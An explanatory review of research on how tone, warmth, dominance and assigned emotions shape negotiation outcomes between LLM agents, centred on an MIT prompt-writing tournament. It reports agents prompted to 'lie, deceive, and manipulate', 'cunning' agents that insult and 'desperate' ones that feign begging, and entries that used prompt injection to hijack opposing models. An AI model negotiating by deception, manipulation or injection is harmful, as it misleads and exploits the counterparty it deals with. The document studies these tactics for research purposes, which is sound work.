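# How conversational style affects negotiation and cooperation between AI agents

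## Bargaining, cooperation and style: the terms and the measures

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers also use these models as agents, which act on someone's behalf. An agent may haggle over a price, settle the terms of a lease or write part of a computer program. If the other party is also a language model, the two communicate in ordinary language.

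People in a negotiation react to courtesy, anger and flattery as well as to the offers themselves. It is less clear whether language models do the same. They learned from human text, in which rude and polite requests tend to draw different replies, so tone might be expected to have some effect on them. The size of that effect is harder to predict, especially relative to the effects of incentives, competence and task design.

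Conversational style is an agent's tone, politeness, assertiveness and expressed emotion, as distinct from what it offers or does. "I could perhaps manage $1,050, if that helps" and "$1,050, final" are the same offer in two styles. The joint outcome is what the agents achieve together, which may mean whether they agree, how much total value they create, or how far they get with a shared task. Style and conduct are hard to separate in practice, because telling an agent to sound cold may also change its offers.

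### Agents, prompts and turns

An LLM agent is a language model with a goal, instructions and the means to act. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment. A bargaining agent needs very few tools. The agents in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) had three, which let them offer a price, accept an offer or end the negotiation.

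One model can play both sides of a negotiation. Researchers start two copies that differ only in their system prompt, a text that each copy receives before the conversation begins and that the other never sees. Anthropic's developer documentation page *System prompts* lists personality and tone among the things a system prompt can set, along with task instructions and rules.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) builds its agents' instructions from five parts. The background gives the agent's role (buyer or seller) and describes the product. The goal is the lowest price for a buyer and the highest for a seller. The constraints set a limit, such as a budget, and the guidelines cover things like brevity and keeping that limit secret. The last part, on tone and persona, names an emotion, says how to behave and requires the agent to show the emotion throughout. Neutral agents received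 only the first four parts, so any average difference between a neutral and an angry agent is due to the fifth.

However, the fifth part covers more than tone. The line for anger includes resisting discount requests, and the line for fear includes avoiding risky concessions. Luca and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the emotion's name and found much the same pattern of agreement. This only partly addresses the problem, since a model may well interpret "anger" as a reason to refuse.

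Once both agents have their prompts, they take turns. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) includes a negotiation between two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in which the seller could not go below $1,000 and the buyer could not go above $1,100. Before each message, the agent wrote out its strategy in parentheses, which the software removed before forwarding the rest. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500 after the buyer refused. The buyer offered $1,000, then raised its bid to $1,050 when the seller turned that down. The seller could have accepted $1,050 but asked for $1,200, reasoning that a higher price was still possible. The two eventually reached a deal.

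Talks end when one side accepts, one side breaks off, or the rounds run out. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement; the rest end in impasse. A deal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many deals were possible. In half of their runs, Luca and colleagues set the buyer's budget at 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both limits. Agents that followed their instructions perfectly would have agreed in at most half of all talks, which makes the low deal rates in that experiment less surprising.

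### Price bargaining, multi-issue bargaining and shared tasks

In price bargaining, the parties settle a single number, the price p. Deng and colleagues write the buyer's gain as v − p and the seller's as p − c, where v is what the item is worth to the buyer and c is what it costs the seller. The two gains add up to v − c, whatever the price. If the value is $1,100 and the cost is $1,000, there is $100 to divide, and each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Negotiation researchers call this distributive bargaining. Leaving aside losses from delay, the pair can lose joint value only by failing to trade when v exceeds c, or by trading when v is below c. Style can therefore change the joint outcome almost entirely through the deal rate, and its other effects only move money between the buyer and the seller.

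When parties bargain over more than one issue, they can increase their combined value by trading one issue for another. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have to settle the move-in date and the length of the lease. The tenant values getting her preferred date at 70 points and her preferred length at 30. The landlord's values are the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 35 + 15 = 50 points, for a total of 100. If the tenant gets the date and the landlord gets the length, each gets 70 points, for a total of 140. Negotiation researchers call such a trade logrolling, and they call bargaining that allows it integrative. The total is the value created, and each party's share is the value it claims. If the landlord wins both issues, the landlord claims 100 points and the tenant gets none, so the total is again 100.

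The two sides can find the trade only if at least one of them learns which issue matters more to the other. Unlike in a pure contest over price, a question about priorities, or a candid answer to one, can therefore raise the total value of the deal to both sides.

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, tested both kinds of bargaining with the same model, GPT-4-turbo, and the same set of personalities. In the single-issue game, two agents divided $100. In the multi-issue game, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, while the other valued them at $3, $2 and $1. An even split is worth $30 to each agent, but if each takes all of its favourite item and they share the bananas equally, each gets $40. The agents agreed in 64.3% of single-issue games and 89.0% of multi-issue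 games. This gap of almost 25 percentage points is not due to conversational style, so it is a useful comparison for the size of the style effects that other experiments report.

In shared tasks, all the agents work towards one goal, so they have no terms to bargain over. Keluskar and colleagues used teams of three agents that wrote code for computer games and teams of five that developed research ideas, and scored each team by the milestones it reached. A hostile tone can still harm such a team if good proposals go unanswered.

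A social dilemma falls between a contest and a shared task, because each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. For example, two fishing fleets share a lake. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each fleet therefore earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does, but if both overfish they each end up with 1 instead of 3. A promise to hold back is cheap talk, a message that takes nothing from the sender's earnings and binds nobody, so a fleet may promise warmly and then either hold back or overfish.

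### More deals or better deals

A tough negotiator may get better terms and fewer agreements. To compare it with a gentler one, the failed talks have to count too:

average result = deal rate × value per deal + (1 − deal rate) × outside option

The outside option is what a party receives if no deal is made. Negotiation textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A buyer bargaining over a chair has a good outside option if a shop sells a similar one at a known price.

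Suppose a ruthless agent gets 60 points per deal and closes 40% of its talks, while a warm agent gets 50 points and closes 70%. If they get nothing when talks fail, the ruthless agent averages 0.4 × 60 = 24 points per negotiation and the warm agent averages 0.7 × 50 = 35. If each instead has an outside option worth x points when talks fail, the averages become 24 + 0.6x and 35 + 0.3x. These are equal when 0.3x = 11, or x ≈ 36.7, and the ruthless agent does better when x is higher than that.

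| Outside option | Ruthless agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 35 |
| 20 | 36 | 41 |
| 36.7 | 46 | 46 |
| 45 | 51 | 48.5 |

An agent loses little by failing to reach a deal if its alternative is nearly as good. The ruthless agent fails more often, so it gains more from each improvement in its alternative.

The experimenter chooses what agents receive if they fail to reach a deal (their outside option), and this choice can decide which style wins. Noh and Chang gave agents nothing without a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a large tournament of bargaining agents at MIT. In its multi-issue talks, each side received 500 points for an impasse, out of a possible 3,500. Both outside options are low, which favours the agent that reaches a deal more often. In price talks, the tournament scored each agent's gain over its outside option,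 so an impasse counted as zero.

Averaging over completed deals alone can reverse the ranking, because it leaves out the ruthless agent's failures. In the example, that agent leads by 60 to 50 per completed deal even where it trails by 24 to 35 overall. Noh and Chang found such a reversal in their single-issue games, where disagreeable agents earned the most per deal but the more accommodating personalities, which defaulted less, earned more across all games.

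Points also don't measure how the other party feels about the deal. Vaccaro and colleagues measured this as counterpart subjective value, the other party's reported satisfaction, using a questionnaire on fairness, the relationship, the result and the process. When the counterpart is a language model, its answers are more generated text and may not reflect satisfaction as a person's would. To check, the researchers had a model rate negotiations from the human's point of view, using transcripts of talks that the human negotiators had already rated. Over 228 cases, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.576, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the human ratings. The model's answers therefore carry some information about human reactions but are a loose substitute for them.

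### Warmth, dominance and agreeableness

Warmth is friendliness, empathy and sociability towards the other party. Dominance is the assertive, competitive pursuit of one's own interest. Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as independent: an agent can be kind while pressing hard for its price, or be cold and concede easily. Agreeableness comes from the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology, and runs from antagonistic and cold to cooperative and kind. It overlaps with warmth but is also partly about conduct, since a person low in agreeableness is selfish and distrustful as well as unfriendly.

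Researchers measure conversational style at different points, and each method has its own weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt that other people had written for warmth and dominance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the researchers also scored a random fifth of the prompts by hand. Agreement was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. The scores are reliable enough to use, but they describe the agent's instructions rather than how it then spoke. People who write warm prompts may also write more careful ones, so an effect of care could be mistaken for an effect of warmth.

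Experimenters avoid that problem when they assign the style themselves. Keluskar and colleagues used seven pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unkind and kind or cold and warm, with a qualifier to set the strength. They told each disagreeable agent that it was very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish and so on. Any difference in results must then come from the prompt, but it may come from wording that does more than set the style. "Uncooperative" is close to an instruction not to agree, and words like "cold" and "harsh" convey general negativity as well as the trait.

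To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers wrote a milder description, in which the agent was direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Pairs of GPT-4o agents with no assigned personality agreed in 37% of price negotiations. They agreed in 1% with the harsh adjectives and 16% with the milder description, so the milder wording still produced a little over half of the drop. It is not a perfect control, because scepticism about consensus could itself discourage a deal. Because wording can affect results in this way, *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), which studies how agents choose partners, uses neutral personality descriptions that each contain one strength and one caveat.

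A third approach is to count features of the messages themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues counted thanks, apologies, questions, hedges such as "maybe", and uses of "we" and "our". They also measured message length, positive wording and how closely each side mimicked the other's phrasing. Keluskar and colleagues sorted what their team agents wrote into questions (Q), disagreements (D), suggestions (S) and acknowledgments (A), and computed

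φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

A team with 20 questions, 10 disagreements, 40 suggestions and 30 acknowledgments has a φ of 0.7. A high φ means that agents keep raising points and seldom acknowledge each other's, but not necessarily that they are hostile. Under the harsh adjectives, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 teams had nearly the same φ, 0.93 and 0.95, but GPT-4o's came largely from disagreements and DeepSeek's mostly from suggestions.

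Counts like these are most useful for checking that an assigned style came through in the conversation. Human readers can also check this. In a study by Luca and colleagues, seven readers judged messages, and their judgments matched the intended emotion in 72% to 86% of cases.

### Whose decision changes

An angry agent may fail to get a deal because it refuses offers itself, or because others walk away from it. Research on human bargaining calls the first an intrapersonal effect, where an assigned style changes the speaker's own decisions, and the second an interpersonal effect, where it changes the listener's decisions. The deal rate alone does not distinguish between the two.

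The rules of a game sometimes show whether a style affected the speaker or the listener. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, only the buyer could accept or reject, and angry buyers ended 87% of talks in rejection, compared with 57% for neutral buyers. Sellers also cut their prices faster for angry buyers, by about 13% of the retail price per round compared with 6%. Anger may therefore have led sellers to concede faster while keeping buyers from accepting the better price. The comparison of speeds is shaky, though, because talks with angry buyers were much shorter, and an average over a few early rounds can exaggerate the pace.

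Keluskar and colleagues looked for the same thing in their records of individual moves. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as agents with no assigned personality (95%), but they hardly ever accepted an offer. Because both agents in a pair had the same personality, some of those refusals may have been reasonable responses to a stingy counterpart.

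A cleaner test gives one agent a style, leaves the other neutral and observes how the neutral one responds. An even better test keeps the offers fixed and changes only the words around them. Deng and colleagues did the opposite and removed the words, although they did not set out to study style. Their agents could send only an offer, an acceptance, a rejection or a notice that the talks were over, so no tone reached the other side. Final prices still moved when the prompt described an agent as busy and keen to close quickly. The description changed how that agent bargained, and it affected the other agent only through the offers and responses it received.

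## The MIT tournament: warm and dominant negotiators compared

In February 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for bargaining agents, which then negotiated with one another. The entrants came from LinkedIn and from negotiation courses in dozens of countries, and their experience of negotiation and AI varied widely. Each entry was a prompt and required no code. The organisers combined the prompt with the details of each negotiation. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

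Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table, a case the entrants had not seen in advance. The entrants then received feedback and had five days to revise their prompts. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job.

The chair seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120. Any price in between left both better off than no deal, so they had $80 to divide. The rental and employment contracts covered several issues.

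Every agent met every other agent in each scenario. The researchers describe one meeting per pair, but they count 38,612 negotiations per scenario, twice the 19,306 pairs that 197 agents can form. Each pair must therefore have met twice, presumably once in each role. MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports nearly 400 negotiations for the winner, which fits two meetings with each of 196 opponents in a single scenario.

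The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported about 120,000 negotiations. The revised version, which preceded publication in the journal PNAS in 2026, reports 180,098, mainly because it adds 64,262 negotiations from the preliminary round. It also analyses the rental and employment contracts separately, which the first version pooled. The figures below come from the revised version unless attributed to the first.

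All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a setting that kept its replies fairly predictable. It had followed prompts more faithfully than the alternatives in pilot tests, and it was cheap enough to run overnight. Because both sides used the same model, one agent could beat another only through its prompt or by luck.

After the feedback from the preliminary round, the 157 entrants who submitted prompts in both rounds wrote agents that were less warm and more dominant on average.

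### How the researchers estimated the effects

Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5's warmth and dominance scores for each prompt to predict the result of each negotiation:

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ is the average difference in results between two agents with the same dominance whose warmth differs by one point. The researchers fitted this equation to the value claimed, the value created and the counterpart's satisfaction. A deal either happens or doesn't, so for deals they replaced the left-hand side with the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a deal divided by the chance of an impasse.

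Each agent uses the same prompt, with one warmth score, in hundreds of negotiations, so its results are linked. If one warm prompt happens to be excellent, its hundreds of good results are not separate evidence that warmth helps. The two parties' results in a single negotiation are also linked. Ordinary regression would ignore both links and badly understate the uncertainty, so the researchers used clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each agent's negotiations and within each pair. Clustering leaves β₁ unchanged but widens its margin of error. It does not address the possibility that warm prompts are better in other ways.

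### Results over all talks and over deals alone

Agents reached deals in 75% of negotiations about a table, 68% about a chair, 69% about employment and 63% about a rental. Warmer agents had higher deal rates in all four scenarios. Dominance had no reliable effect on the deal rate in any of them.

In each of the three final-round scenarios, one extra point of warmth added about 0.01 to the log-odds of a deal. An extra 50 points would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.65, enough to raise an agent's deal rate from 57% to 69%. That increase is substantial, though smaller than the gap of almost 25 percentage points that Noh and Chang found between single-issue and multi-issue games. The effect of warmth was about twice as large in the table talks.

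The table below uses the regression estimates to show the change in an agent's own result associated with 50 more points of warmth or dominance. "n.s." marks estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Scenario | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$1 (n.s.) |
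| Chair | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | −17 (n.s.) | +10 (n.s.) |

Warm agents earned more across all their negotiations in every scenario, although they earned less per completed deal in three of the four. In the rental contract scenario, an agent 50 points higher in warmth earned about 90 fewer points per completed deal. Since 63% of negotiations ended in a deal, this lowered its average score by about 57 points per negotiation. But the warmer agent also closed roughly 12 more deals per hundred negotiations, and a typical deal gave each side about 2,250 points more than an impasse, which raised its average by around 260 points. The net gain is a little over 200 points, close to the regression's direct estimate of 226.

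The first version of the paper reached the same conclusion for the multi-issue contracts, where warm agents claimed less in each deal but did better overall because they reached more deals. For price talks, it found no reliable link between warmth and the money an agent claimed, whereas the revised version finds a positive link for both the table and the chair. The evidence for dominance is now more mixed. In the first version, dominant agents claimed more per deal in the multi-issue contracts, but the revised version's separate analyses support this for the employment contract and not for the rental. In the chair talks, dominant agents claimed more money even when failed talks were included.

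Warm agents also created more total value in the multi-issue talks, nearly all of it by avoiding impasses. Among completed deals, warmth made no detectable difference to the total, so the results don't suggest that warm agents were better at finding mutually beneficial trades. Increasing dominance by 50 points lowered the total value of a completed deal by only about 17 points. A rental deal was worth about 5,500 points to the two parties together, and an impasse was worth 1,000. If every deal were worth exactly 5,500, a deal rate of 63% would produce an average of 3,835, close to the actual average of 3,807.

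Counterpart satisfaction followed the same pattern. Counterparts gave warm agents clearly higher scores across all talks, but among completed rental deals the average was about 5.6 almost regardless of style, and 50 extra points of warmth raised it by less than 0.02. The overall averages imply a score of about 2.3 after failed rental talks. The models that filled in the questionnaires were therefore responding mostly to whether there was a deal, and hardly at all to how kindly the other side had treated them.

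The researchers also added the opponent's warmth and dominance to the equation. In every scenario, an agent gained more from meeting a warm opponent than from being warm itself. In the rental talks, each point of the opponent's warmth was worth 6.5 points to an agent, compared with about 4.6 for each point of its own. Among completed deals, an agent gained 1.68 points for each point of the opponent's warmth and lost 1.75 for each point of its own. A warm agent thus helped both sides by making agreement more likely, but conceded part of the gains to the other side.

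### The language of warm and dominant agents

The scores behind the effects above describe the prompts, but they also correlated with how the agents spoke. In the first version, a prompt's warmth correlated at 0.67 with how often the agent expressed gratitude. It correlated at 0.37 both with words like "we" and "our" and with subjunctive phrases such as "would you be open to". Dominance correlated at −0.41 with subjunctives and at 0.31 with direct questions. Dominant agents also used fewer hedges. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that dominant agents used questions to extract information and so win better terms.

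The revised version contradicts part of that account. Gratitude still rises with warmth and falls with dominance. But warm agents now ask more questions, about 0.2 more per message for a 50-point increase in warmth, and dominance has no clear relation to questions. Dominant agents hedge slightly more than others, whereas in the first version they hedged less. The revised analysis includes the table talks and estimates the effect of each trait with the other held constant, and either change could have altered the results. The results no longer support the explanation that dominance works through probing questions.

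The finding about gratitude is the best supported of these. It suggests that warm prompts produced warmer messages, at least in this respect, but it does not show that the thanks caused the deals.

### Four entries

The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. It told the agent to "lie, deceive, and manipulate", to attack the other side's arguments and never to show weakness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away because of these tactics, and that the agent gained little value because so many of its negotiations ended in impasse.

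One of its published chair negotiations suggests a different explanation. The agent, as the seller, opened at $150. The buyer offered $125, which was $85 more than the seller could get from the shop and $5 more than the buyer needed to pay elsewhere. The seller refused and demanded $140, but also mentioned that it could sell the chair back for $40, revealing how weak its alternative was. The buyer lowered its offer to $120, the seller called that laughable, and the buyer left to buy from the shop.

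The insults may have had no effect. The buyer pointed to its budget and the shop's price, both sound reasons to refuse $140. The deal failed because the seller refused an excellent offer, which was an intrapersonal effect of its instructions. A polite agent with the same demands would have deserved the same answer. This is only one conversation, but it shows that a high impasse rate alone is not evidence that counterparts react to rudeness.

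"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt described it as a therapist, not a negotiator, and instructed it to build rapport, name the other side's emotions and ask about their lives. The prompt also instructed it to open with an extreme offer, keep its own limit secret and use anything the other side revealed. In a published chair sale, it praised the buyer, asked about the buyer's plans for the chair and came down in small steps from $150 to $126, with a cushion included. The buyer accepted, although the shop charged $120.

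"Mr. Nice Guy" also scored 95 for warmth but only 20 for dominance. As a seller it opened at $100, thanked the buyer in every message and settled for $80, exactly halfway between the two sides' alternatives. The $46 gap between the two negotiators' prices fits Walsh's summary that warmth alone was not enough and that agents also had to press their own interests. Across the whole tournament, though, Vaccaro and colleagues found little sign that warmth and dominance strengthened each other's effects, which seemed simply to add up.

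"NegoMate" won overall, ranking first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. Its prompt required a long analysis before bargaining, covering the agent's role, its objectives in order of importance and the point at which it should walk away. The agent then wrote a short plan with an opening position, key arguments and a schedule of concessions. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the first version of the paper, the winning approach reached deals in 81% of its talks. NegoMate's instructions dealt mainly with preparation, so its success is better evidence that competence helps than that tone does.

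Some entries also did well at claiming value by using prompt injection, which is a technical attack rather than a conversational style. The attacker sends text that tricks the opposing model into following the attacker's instructions.

### Whether warmth caused the extra deals

The entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and a warm prompt can also contain careful instructions. The prompt for Therapist 2.0, for example, included an instruction to take any deal better than the agent's alternative and a reminder that a buyer wants a low price. Both would help a cold agent too, and the first could raise the deal rate without any warmth.

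The opposite problem arises at the cold end of the scale, where an agent can fail for reasons other than its lack of warmth. An entry named "Loser" consisted entirely of the sentence "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. As a chair seller, it insisted on $200 until the buyer left. The regression counts this as a failure by an agent with no warmth, although it plainly failed because its author had told it to. One such entry among 197 cannot produce the whole pattern, but short and careless prompts would also tend to get low warmth scores, since they contain few instructions about empathy or anything else.

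The scores also measure more than style. GPT-4.5's instructions listed advice on improving the counterpart's satisfaction as an example of warmth, and opening offers and the use of outside options as examples of dominance. Two prompts that require the same tone could therefore receive different scores because they recommend different tactics.

The researchers limited their equation to warmth and dominance because they feared that many more variables would make the estimates unstable. The equation therefore has no term for a prompt's length, clarity or use of chain-of-thought reasoning. If warm prompts tended to be more thorough, β₁ includes some of the benefit of thoroughness. An experiment that randomly assigned tone and kept the rest of the prompt the same would separate the two effects. In the tournament, warmth was associated with more deals, but how much warmth itself contributed is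 unknown.

### Stronger models and unequal alternatives

Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, which kept ability equal but tied the results to that model's weaknesses. Almost a third of chair talks failed even though a price that suited both sides always existed, and one buyer paid $126 for a $120 chair. Warm negotiators did better because fewer of their talks failed, so their advantage would be much smaller with a model that rarely fails to reach a deal. They could well still earn less per deal.

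Newer models seem to bargain better. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business-school students. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compares more than 30 models over more than 5,000 games. Greater capability raised the value the parties achieved together, but also increased what stronger agents took from weaker ones. Neither result shows how warmth affects a stronger model, but they suggest that the MIT estimates may not apply to current agents. They also suggest that differences in ability, which the tournament excluded by design, can matter a great deal when the two sides use different models.

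Unequal power could also reduce the value of warmth. Jared Curhan, the MIT negotiation researcher who co-led the competition, told Walsh that "warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme". A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating until there is a deal, however coldly the other side behaves. In that case, the stronger side doesn't need warmth to avoid an impasse.

Good alternatives can also weaken the case for warmth, because an agent's average result depends on what it receives when talks fail. In the rental negotiations, if the agents behaved exactly as before, an impasse would have to be worth about 2,300 points instead of 500 before the loss within each deal outweighed the gain from extra deals. That margin is wide, but a company with several interchangeable suppliers may have a much smaller one.

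### Niceness in Axelrod's tournaments

Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their competition on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and they present their result as support for his. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the two fishing fleets described earlier. He found that the high-scoring programs were "nice".

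Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It could not be friendly or rude, because the programs only made moves and exchanged no messages.

Warmth and niceness in this sense are different traits, and an agent can have one without the other. Therapist 2.0 spoke kindly while exploiting everything the other side disclosed, whereas a curt agent could keep every promise and retaliate only when the other side broke one. The parallel Vaccaro and colleagues draw therefore depends largely on using "nice" in two senses.

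The reason for success also differs. In Axelrod's games the same two programs met many times in a row, so a program that defected could lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the match. The MIT agents carried no memory from one negotiation to the next, so they could not earn a reputation for fairness or suffer later for an insult. Any benefit of warmth had to appear within a single conversation. Vaccaro and colleagues ask whether the benefit would grow or shrink if agents remembered earlier encounters.

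### How a score depends on the other entrants

Axelrod's results also illustrate a weakness of tournaments in general, which is that a program's rank depends on its opponents. A more forgiving program called Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament if somebody had entered it. When somebody entered the same program in the second tournament, against different opponents, it finished 24th.

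An invented example shows how this could affect warm and ruthless negotiators. Suppose two warm agents earn 50 points each when they meet, and two ruthless agents never agree and earn nothing. When a ruthless agent meets a warm one, it earns 60 and the warm agent earns 20. If half the entrants are warm, a warm agent averages 35 points and a ruthless one 30. If 90% are warm, a warm agent averages 47 and a ruthless one 54. The two styles earn the same when two-thirds of the entrants are warm, and at that point no entrant can gain by switching styles.

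Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues use this reasoning in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to evaluate agents that divide a set of items. They treat choosing an agent as a move in a larger game, which they call a meta-game. They estimate how each agent performs against each of the others, then look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents from which no participant would gain by switching. They judge each agent by how it does in that mix, so its score doesn't depend on how many people submitted each kind of opponent.

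The study compared nine language model variants and some simpler programs. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance between total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so an agent that does well against flexible opponents can still do badly against a rigid one.

The MIT researchers did not do this analysis. Their estimates are averages over the 254 agents in the preliminary round and the 197 in the final. They included the opponent's warmth only as a separate term, which adds the same amount whatever the agent's own style. To find out whether warmth helps less when most other agents are warm, they would have needed a term that multiplies the two agents' warmth scores. If companies all deployed warm agents, as the tournament results seem to support, a ruthless newcomer might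 do much better than The Art of the Deal did.

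## Experiments that assign an emotion or a personality to a bargaining agent

Some researchers give every agent the same bargaining instructions but a different emotion or personality. This avoids the main weakness of the MIT tournament, where the warm prompts may simply have been better written.

### Insults and begging in early experiments

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, software for running bargaining games between language models. In one game, an agent with $100 proposes how much to give the other. They can exchange counteroffers, but both get nothing if they never agree. Both agents ran on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and the proposer had no assigned personality. The other agent was a plain copy, a "desperate" agent that begged, or a "cunning" one told to insult and humiliate the proposer. Each pairing played 80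 games.

The plain agent almost never got more than $50. The cunning agent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but it averaged only about $49, roughly the same as the plain agent. The win rate doesn't reflect failed talks, because it leaves out ties and a game without a deal counts as a tie at zero. Begging was more profitable, and Bianchi and colleagues report that feigned desperation could raise an agent's payoff by 20% against standard GPT-4.

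In one published game, an agent assigned a cunning personality mocked and rejected an offer of $50 and ended up with $60. A polite refusal might have worked just as well.

Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, gave random personalities to GPT-4 buyers and sellers, who haggled over second-hand goods in 1,499 conversations. Fifteen adjectives described each agent's Big Five traits. The traits varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They concluded that the agents broadly resembled people, for whom agreeableness slightly hurts in competitive bargaining and helps in cooperative settings. However, the adjectives for agreeableness included "stingy" and "generous", which describe an agent's offers as much as its tone.

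### Six emotions for buyers and sellers

Luca and colleagues tested emotions on a much larger scale in August 2026. They assigned each buyer and seller one of six states: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or a neutral state. Each of the 36 possible pairs negotiated over 350 real products, from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property. Every pair negotiated over each product three times with a high budget and three times with a low one, for a total of 75,600 negotiations per model. The study tested five models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest of these date from 2025. The buyer and seller always used the same model.

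The seller named a price in each round and the buyer replied. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reply was an acceptance, a rejection or a move to continue bargaining. Talks that reached the round limit counted as failures.

The table below shows the results by buyer emotion, averaged over all models and seller emotions. The discount is the reduction from the retail price in completed deals. The last column is the discount multiplied by the deal rate, so a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero.

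| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Buyer rejected | Out of rounds | Discount per deal | Saving per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
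| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Happy buyers made almost twice as many deals as neutral ones and got a slightly larger discount. Fearful buyers got the largest discount but closed so few deals that they saved far less overall. They would have needed an average discount of about 83% to match the happy buyers' total savings at that deal rate. Angry buyers bought almost nothing, and paid close to the full price when they did buy.

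These averages assume that a buyer saves nothing when talks fail. If it could instead get a discount of x from another shop, the happy buyer would save 2.9% + 0.711x on average and the fearful buyer 0.6% + 0.965x. The two are equal when x is about 9%. Above that, the fearful buyer would save more, provided both behaved as before.

Fearful buyers succeeded partly because some sellers broke their own limits. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, sellers facing fearful buyers sold for an average of 4.1% below wholesale cost.

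With every model, happy buyers had the highest deal rate and angry buyers had the lowest or nearly the lowest. Happiness raised the deal rate from 8% to 34% with DeepSeek-R1, but only from 23% to 28% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Impossible deals and instructions for the wrong role

The paper reports only deal rates pooled across both budgets. The low budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal at that budget had to be priced above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. At most 1.8% of any model's negotiations ended above the buyer's budget, and at most 2.7% ended below the seller's cost. Most deals must therefore have come from the half of negotiations with the high budget. Deal rates in that half could be up to twice the published ones, or about 58% for happy buyers, 31% for neutral buyers and 0.8% for angry buyers.

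Even these rates are low. In the high-budget half, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price, which was the seller's starting price. Neutral buyers could have bought at once, yet at least 69% of their talks failed. These agents negotiated poorly even without an emotion, and an emotion prompt may have less effect on an agent that reliably recognises a good deal.

Another problem is that some prompts may not suit the agent's role. Luca and colleagues list one behavioural instruction per emotion, with no separate versions for buyers and sellers, and several make sense only for a seller. The instruction for fear, for example, includes protecting margins, and the one for happiness includes "aiming for strong margins". If buyers received the same instructions, an angry buyer was told to resist discount requests, which a seller would not make. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025),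 which tested seven personas in a similar trading game, has the opposite mismatch in an example prompt that instructs a seller to beg in order to reduce the amount it has to spend.

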